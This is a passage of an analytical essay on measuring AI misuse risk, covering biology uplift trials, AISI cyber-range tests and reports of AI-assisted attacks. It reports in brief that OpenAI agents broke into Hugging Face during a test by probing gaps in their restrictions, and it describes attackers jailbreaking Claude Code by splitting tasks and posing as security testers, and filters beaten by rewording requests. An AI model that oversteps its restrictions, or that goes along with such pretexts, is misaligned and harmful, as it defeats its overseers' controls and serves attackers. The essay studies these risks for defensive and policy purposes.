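The MIT exercise showed that chatbots would discuss pandemics with beginners, but not that the beginners gained much. Reports from experts who test chatbots for AI companies do not show this either. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, quotes the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who found one chatbot's answers "chilling". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

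Relman is well placed to judge whether an answer is correct, but not whether a beginner could use it. The companies' reply isn't decisive either, since a chatbot might still save someone a long, fruitless search through public information. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting everything in one answer, rather than having to hunt for the pieces, makes a "pretty stark qualitative difference".

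Measuring uplift turns this disagreement into a comparison. One common measure is the risk ratio:

uplift = share who succeed with AI ÷ share who succeed without it

If 20 in 100 people complete a task with a chatbot and 10 in 100 complete it without one, the uplift is 2. An uplift of 1 means the chatbot made no difference. The result depends heavily on who takes part, what counts as success and what the comparison group may use. Search engines now show AI summaries above their results, so researchers have to keep the comparison group away from those summaries as well as from chatbots.

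Companies had a practical reason to want such a number. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 promised stricter safeguards for any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines or textbooks allow. Applying that rule requires an estimate of how well people do with those sources alone.

### Trials of written plans

In the two trials of January 2024, participants wrote plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had small teams play attackers in invented scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Experts then scored the plans for viability. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The main comparison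 involved only 36 people. The chatbots were public versions that sometimes refused to answer, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each half to use the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). The biologists assigned GPT-4 used a version without the usual refusals. On a 10-point accuracy scale, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among biologists and 0.25 points higher among students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

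Both results are now historical, because the models are long out of date. The trials did show that an alarming transcript could look less alarming next to results from a comparison group. But neither trial required participants to make anything, and biologists often say their work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing a task and can't easily put into words.

### Trials in the laboratory

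Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, ran a pilot to see whether uplift in practical skill could be measured. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

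With only ten people, that difference means very little. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would land in the ChatGPT group by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper reports that after a second attempt, four of five had succeeded in the ChatGPT group and three of five in the internet group, but the individual attempts it describes add up to only two successes for the internet group. Staff also helped people who got stuck.

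The pilot was useful mainly for its observations. An earlier version of ChatGPT that the team tried out often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders people, because statistically convincing samples would be too hard to get.

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomized controlled trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models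 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The tasks used harmless materials to imitate stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of them: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from chatbots cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

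The interval is so wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. Once they saw how low the real rates were, they combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which treats each task as partly informative about the others. They estimated that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less trust than a planned analysis because the team chose the model after seeing that the planned analysis was largely uninformative.

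Other results also suggested that chatbots helped modestly. In the cell task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those in the chatbot group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with chatbots came to think less of them, while people without chatbots became more convinced that they were missing out.

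### Why a computer-based trial found much more

In the same month, February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a large effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some sets. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without chatbots. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the coding tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition.

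Novices with chatbots were roughly three and a half times as accurate as novices without them, a large difference. The paper's adjusted figures are over 17% and about 5%. Its headline result is that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval given for that number, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5 to 95. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives about 22 to 100, or 18% accuracy, which fits the adjusted figures.

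On one test of practical virology questions, novices with chatbots averaged 27.7% and experts without them averaged 22.2%. But on a long virology design task, novices with chatbots did no better than participants without them (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, much of the chatbots' help on other tasks came from finding the right source.

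The two February results are compatible, mainly because the tasks differ. Someone can copy out a correct answer to a question without understanding it, but growing cells requires recognising a healthy cell, keeping the dish clean and noticing when something has gone wrong. One mistake can ruin several days' work.

The way the trials counted success also affects what they could detect. Suppose chatbots raise the chance of completing each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 12.5%, or from about five people to ten in groups of this size. The odds ratio is about 2. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large, so a real and worrying improvement could easily have gone unnoticed in the main result.

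Some of the help evidently didn't carry over from the computer to the laboratory. The pooled laboratory estimate has a likely upper limit of 2.62, well below the three-and-a-half-fold gain on the computer, so small numbers alone don't explain the difference.

A later look at the transcripts suggests that bad advice contributed to that loss, along with a lack of tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a list before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 finished, so most of the failures seemed to come from the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that many had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method.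 If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%, not 21%.

People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in hands-on work, so 41% probably overstates how well novices in general would do. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models handled badly written questions less well. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems reasonable, but better advice in a transcript isn't yet a measured improvement in what people can do.

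### Whether the 2023 warnings were premature

In April 2024, with an executive order already in force, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argued that the previous year's warnings had gone beyond the evidence. The criticism was largely fair given what was public at the time. The MIT exercise had no comparison group, Anthropic had published only a summary of its work with experts, and the two trials of January 2024 had found no significant effect.

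The defence of the warnings is that they were mostly about later models. Amodei had spoken of a risk two or three years away, and a trial of GPT-4 could not show what its successors would do. Some of the proposed remedies, such as screening DNA orders, would be worth having even if chatbots turned out to be useless to attackers.

Later results support the warnings about knowledge better than those about practical ability. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anthropic ran its own small trials of written plans, and the uplift it found contributed to the stricter safeguards it put on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But the Active Site trial took place at the start of the period Amodei had named, July 2025 to July 2026, and the best models available then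 did not supply everything a novice lacked.

Biosecurity specialists had expected a different result. During the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 of them to predict its results, along with 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives their predictions for the share of participants who would complete the three core tasks, as reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

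| | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity specialist fell between the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues rank the virologists last, though the groups are small and the differences between them uncertain. The virologists arguably misjudged novices more than AI. Dividing one median by the other implies, crudely, that they expected chatbots to multiply success by 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, while the superforecasters expected a doubling.

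The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most didn't lower their estimates; 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. So they considered the trial relevant to the danger but far from decisive. Asked to imagine a future trial in which chatbots made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%.

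### What drew the specialists in

The release of chatbots explains the timing best. Brundage and colleagues published their report on misuse in 2018, but the MIT exercise, the Senate testimony and the executive order all came within a year of ChatGPT's release. The drug-discovery paper is an exception, because its idea came from people who already worked on chemical and biological weapons.

Earlier interests explain which experts came to AI risk. Guerra describes her path in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). After a doctorate in cancer research, she moved into policy and joined the federal government about six months before the covid pandemic, which she calls "an activating moment". The pandemic led her to biosecurity. She worked at the White House, and then came to AI through a job defined by misuse, building up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks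 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. She is only one person, but her path seems natural for the field.

Money made the larger trials possible. The Active Site trial had grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and from Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design. Much larger sums followed. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such funding may well recruit people, but it came too late to have recruited those who were testifying in 2023. A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial told METR's readers that the main obstacle to further trials is a shortage of talent,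 not cost.

The misuse framing played a smaller part in recruiting biosecurity specialists than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 account might suggest. These specialists were thinking in terms of misuse long before anyone applied the word to AI. The framing probably made them welcome, because AI companies and officials who worried about misuse knew to consult them. It also shaped what the specialists measured.

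### What uplift trials leave out

The trials count successes and were not designed to measure whether a chatbot makes a well-meaning beginner more likely to have an accident. Yet Zhang and colleagues mention harm from careless people with good intentions, and the outbreak forecasts covered laboratory leaks as well as attacks. Researchers using an accident framing would have made beginners' accidents a high priority.

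Most of the attention has gone to novices, who are numerous but furthest from being able to make a biological weapon. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists gained more than students, though not significantly more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model on a written exercise. A government weapons programme already has trained staff and laboratories, so a trial of whether undergraduates can keep cells alive has almost no bearing on it. The relevant question for such a programme is whether AI makes skilled people faster or lets them attempt something new. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents already let experts test far more designs than before.

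Those agents can increasingly run specialised biological models, which produce DNA or protein sequences rather than text. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, Hindustan Times reports. These viruses don't infect people, but a trial that compares a chatbot with a search engine can't measure this kind of help, because a search engine can't return a sequence that nobody has made yet.

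The Active Site trial also left out defences outside the AI system. The team supplied the materials and the laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting notice. Guerra's team at RAND proposes four layers of defence: limiting access to dangerous information, screening orders for genetic material, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack quickly enough, and tracing it well enough, to deter the next one. A chatbot that doubled a novice's skill could leave the danger much the same if screening works, but would matter much more if screening is patchy. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

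Motive is even harder to study, because the participants were paid volunteers and very few people want to start an epidemic. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". If the people who want to carry out such an attack are rarely the people who can, AI is dangerous to the extent that it brings motive and ability together, and a trial can measure only ability.

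Finally, an uplift trial assumes that a person does the work. In the computer-based trial, chatbots working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Laboratory work still requires a person, but an attack that happens entirely on a computer may not require a novice.

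## Capability tests and attack reports from cybersecurity specialists

An attack on a computer network doesn't require a laboratory, and an AI system may be able to carry one out by itself, so researchers can test the system directly without recruiting novices to use it. The people who know how to build such tests come from computer security. In their 2018 report on malicious use, Brundage and colleagues urged AI researchers to learn from that field.

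### The 2018 report and its authors

Few of the report's 26 authors worked in computer security. The clearest exceptions were Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, a security software company. Anderson had already co-written a 2017 paper on how malware evades detection software. Eleven other authors belonged to two university centres that studied threats to humanity's survival, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Three worked at OpenAI, and others studied autonomous weapons, political violence or law.

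Dario Amodei, who had led the 2016 paper on accidents, was also an author, as was Helen Toner, who later co-wrote the 2021 brief on AI accidents. Some of the same people were working on both misuse and accidents at this stage.

The Oxford workshop behind the report was called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", so the organisers evidently had misuse in mind when choosing whom to invite. One participant was Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor who had written a standard textbook on security engineering. This is fairly good evidence that the misuse framing brought a few security experts into the discussion, if only for a day or two.

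The report divides its subject into digital, physical and political security. Digital security covers attacks on computers and on the people who use them. Attackers used to have to choose between sending a crude message to thousands of people and writing a convincing one to a single victim, and the report predicted that AI would remove this trade-off. Physical security covers attacks with drones or on machines such as self-driving cars. Political security covers propaganda, faked videos and mass surveillance, which the report considered most worrying in authoritarian states.

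Besides red teaming, the authors recommended borrowing other practices from computer security. They suggested that people who find a flaw in an AI system report it privately to its developer before publishing, as security researchers often do with software. They also wanted security specialists to forecast which advances in AI would make cyberattacks more effective, a task now done partly through capability tests.

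### DEF CON and the protection of model weights

The largest early test of chatbots by security professionals took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,000 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop to try to make models from eight companies produce faulty or harmful output. The White House supported the event. One of its organisers was the AI Village, a group of security researchers who had run sessions on machine learning at the conference since 2018.

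Some challenges were ordinary security problems, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. In others, participants tried to make a model state falsehoods or discriminate against a group of people. The event applied a method from computer security to problems that AI ethics researchers study. Rumman Chowdhury, another organiser, had led a team at Twitter that studied harm from the company's algorithms. The event took place nine months after ChatGPT's release, so the new models probably explain the size of the crowd better than the 2018 report does. Some of the interest was older, however, as the AI Village shows.

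*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, deals with theft, a problem even closer to the profession's usual work. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The team described 38 ways to steal or misuse weights and set out five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The team thought that reaching the highest level would take much more investment over the following years. Dan Lahav, a co-author, also co-founded Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for their developers.

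In work on preventing the theft of model weights, the AI company is a potential victim, and its security staff can treat the weights as they would any other valuable file. They only need to believe that somebody wants to steal the weights, and can do the work without a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe. That probably made it easy for security professionals to start working on this part of AI risk.

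### From safety institutes to security institutes

Engineers generally use "safety" for protection against unintended harm and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. Politicians use the words more loosely, as two name changes in 2025 showed.

On 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government had founded the institute in 2023 to test advanced AI. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) gave much the same explanation in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary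 committee.

"Security" here mainly meant a list of subjects. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* similarly distinguished the two words by subject, treating "safety" as broader because it also includes misinformation and AI's effects on society.

Officials disagreed with the press about how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek called the announcement a significant departure from the institute's original 2023 mandate to explore all the risks, including social harms. Computing, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, likewise took it to mean that the institute would focus on cybersecurity and crime instead of bias and free speech.

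The institute had tested AI systems' hacking abilities since 2023, so that work predated the new name. But the government had once included social harms in the institute's mandate and now expressly excluded bias. Researchers who studied bias no longer had grounds to seek the institute's attention, however much of its time they had received before.

Some kinds of accident remained in scope after the change. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records a ministerial statement in which the government accepted that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious users. Afterwards, the institute still described its field as "AI safety and security research".

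Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had proposed using STPA on AI systems, worried instead that the institute might do too little for security, since AI models have weaknesses of their own that an enemy could exploit. The institute was going to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could let military AI pass as safe before it was ready. She wanted evaluators who were independent of industry partnerships.

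The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that censorship and regulation had been justified as national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden weaknesses in systems from "adversaries", and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

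Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found the language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick wanted AI to meet national security standards without those standards limiting anyone. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more relaxed and welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

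The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the new name. Cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists already have tests that can demonstrate a risk before it harms anyone. Someone worried about a gradual loss of privacy has no comparable test and would struggle to get that harm onto CAISI's list.

### How a simulated attack is scored

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which security professionals have long used for training and competitions. An AI model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

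A real attacker has to combine many such skills, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network and divides an attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. It sets a fixed limit on how much text each model can read and write, runs the exercise several times, and records how many steps the model completes and how often it finishes all 32.

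In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps distinguishes a model that fails at the second step from one that fails at the last, even though neither finishes. But the steps aren't equally hard, so an average of 22 doesn't mean the model was about two-thirds of the way to a successful attack.

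When a task has many steps, small improvements at each step can also greatly raise the completion rate. As a rough approximation, suppose that each step has the same independent chance p of success, so the chance of finishing all 32 steps is p³². Raising p by about two percentage points, from about 96.3% to about 98.4%, then doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

The institute soon reported such a doubling. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, the increase could easily be luck. If both versions were equally good and finished nine times in total, the newer one would still do at least this much better almost one time in five. There is better evidence of progress from a second range, Cooling Tower, an attack on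 industrial equipment that no model had finished before. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

These ranges were easy targets because they had known weaknesses and no staff trying to stop the attack, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

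### How quickly the tasks get longer

To measure the trend, the institute uses a separate set of shorter tasks and estimates how long a human expert would take on each. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given reliability, here 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes. If horizons double every d months, then after t months

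horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, the institute estimated that models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time for models since late 2024 to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

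The direction is clear, but the exact rate is much less certain. The institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its limit could no longer be measured with this set. The institute also restricts each model to a small amount of text to keep results comparable, which understates what newer models can do. Leaving out any single earlier model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that the estimate does not depend heavily on any one of them.

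### Results since September 2026

The institute responded by spending five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger protections than the earlier ranges, and the designers did not deliberately build a route through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

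On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
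| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The five hours in Engadget's headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the model's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

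The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than the institute intended. The simulated company was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The institute expects the models can do more than they showed, and it called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

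In September, Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, which makes its results a useful check. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are a poor guide to what is difficult for the models. Both sets of tests show a large improvement between the models, but they differ on how much is left to solve, since Zero Energy is now too easy for GPT-6.2 Astra and the elite challenges were still too hard for GPT-6 Astra.

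### Reports of real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described how a group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. A few of the attacks succeeded. The attackers had broken the work into innocent-looking pieces and told the model that it was helping a security company test its defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

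Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account because the company didn't name the victims or publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could have looked for in their own records. Several security researchers criticised the omission, and some also doubted that the AI had been as independent as Anthropic suggested. Anthropic first stated that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

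Anthropic had reasons to withhold details, since victims usually want privacy and investigations may still be under way. It also volunteered embarrassing facts about Claude, which had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Its account is probably right that the attacks happened and that Claude did much of the routine work. The percentage of steps credited to Claude deserves less trust as a measure of its importance, because it doesn't show how far the attackers would have got without AI.

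Reports from autumn 2026 come from more sources. In November, the European Commission confirmed an attack that it called "an AI generated cyber campaign". Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that the European Union's computer emergency team had detected ARTEX, a freely available tool that uses a language model to run attacks largely by itself. Microsoft then found hackers linked to China and North Korea using the same tool. Because two organisations identified the same software in separate attacks, their reports have a kind of corroboration that Anthropic's account lacked. DiMolfetta's *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026) reports that Google also described Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI for tasks that included analysing stolen information and impersonating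 recruiters.

Counts of attacks are harder to interpret. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* reports a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many of which saw breaches rise by 30 to 100 percent in a year. Some of these firms sell help after a breach, and the counts included all breaches, not only those that involved AI. Even for a single attack, the role of AI can be unclear. Engadget called an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions AI-powered, but Khaleej Times' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026) reports only that the department called it a cyberattack.

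The number of reported attacks also depends on the defenders:

reported attacks = attacks × share detected × share disclosed

If defenders detect 20 of every 100 attacks and victims disclose half of those, the public hears of 10. If better tools then raise detection to 40, the public hears of 20, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. AI companies can monitor only the people who use their services, so they have no record of a hacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

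The tests and the reports are most useful together. Zero Energy shows that the newest models can find an original route into a protected network when nobody is defending it. After its own breach in November, the Canadian government said that many of the techniques were well known and that AI mainly helped attackers find and use weaknesses faster. So far, attackers seem to be gaining more speed than originality from AI. That could change fairly soon, because open-weight models trailed the leading ones by only 6 to 10 months in the institute's 2025 tests, and AISI has since found smaller gaps.

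### An opponent who looks for the weak point

Computer security specialists assume an intelligent adversary who attacks wherever a defence is weakest. The accident framing assumes no opponent, as do the likelihood scores in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). These assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

Suppose a chatbot's filter misses one in every 1,000 ways of wording a forbidden request. Someone who makes such a request once by accident has a 0.1% chance of getting through, which an engineer might accept. An attacker who tries 3,000 different wordings has a chance of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can then use a successful wording every day and share it with others. People trained in security therefore find little reassurance in a low average failure rate and want to know how hard it is to find the worst case.

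Assuming an adversary can be useful even when no human attacker is involved. An AI agent that pursues a goal persistently may search for gaps in its restrictions much as a hacker would. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A security specialist is better prepared for that behaviour than an engineer who expects components to fail at random. The assumption is less useful when there is no adversary and a system harms people simply because its owner uses it as intended.

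### Harm from authorised users, and rivalry between states

A benefits office might use an AI system that wrongly rejects more applications from one ethnic group than from another. A security review could find nothing wrong, because the staff have permission to use the system, nobody has tampered with it, and no data has leaked. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues classed algorithmic bias as unintentional misuse and set it aside, partly because other researchers were already giving it more attention. That division of labour was reasonable for one report, but it leaves a more serious gap when a government's main testing institute adopts it.

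Surveillance is a harder case because the user may be the state itself. The 2018 report treated mass surveillance as a threat to political security and noted that the same tools can be used to catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens. The British institute now works with the Home Office on criminal misuse, which gives it access to people who understand crime but means it is not well placed to ask whether the authorities are misusing AI.

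CAISI's mission includes assessing how the United States compares with rival states. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Such a test can help defenders prepare, but officials could also take a strong Chinese result as a reason to rush out American models with less testing. Cyber range scores would not measure that effect.

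## Historical comparison and argument from international relations scholars

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who both come from international relations, argued mainly by historical comparison when they described structural risks from AI in 2019. They looked at how an earlier technology had changed governments' incentives and asked whether AI might have a similar effect. The structural risks they described are outcomes that nobody chose, which international relations scholars often study. For example, if American officials respond to a strong Chinese test result by rushing out their own models, Chinese officials may hurry in return, and both countries may end up relying on systems that neither considers well tested.

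### The argument of the 2019 essay

Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm, such as the person who misused a system. These people then propose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, or punishment for the culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the chain of causes is often much longer and offers more opportunities to intervene.

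To look for a structural cause, we can ask how much the risk would fall if one person or firm had behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations it would hardly fall at all. They compared this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than what set off the snow. Suppose 20 hikers cross a slope and each has an independent 10% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If one hiker stays at home, the risk falls only to 86%, but if a gentler slope halves each hiker's chance, it falls to 64%. One hiker's choice matters more in a smaller group. If there are only two hikers and one stays at home, the risk falls from 19% to 10%.

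Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI and its surroundings influence each other, and that AI can change a situation so that even competent, well-meaning people feel pressure to take risks. Their main example was nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back, called a second-strike capability. This depends on weapons the enemy can't find, such as missiles on submarines, and some analysts think AI could help find them by processing far more data.

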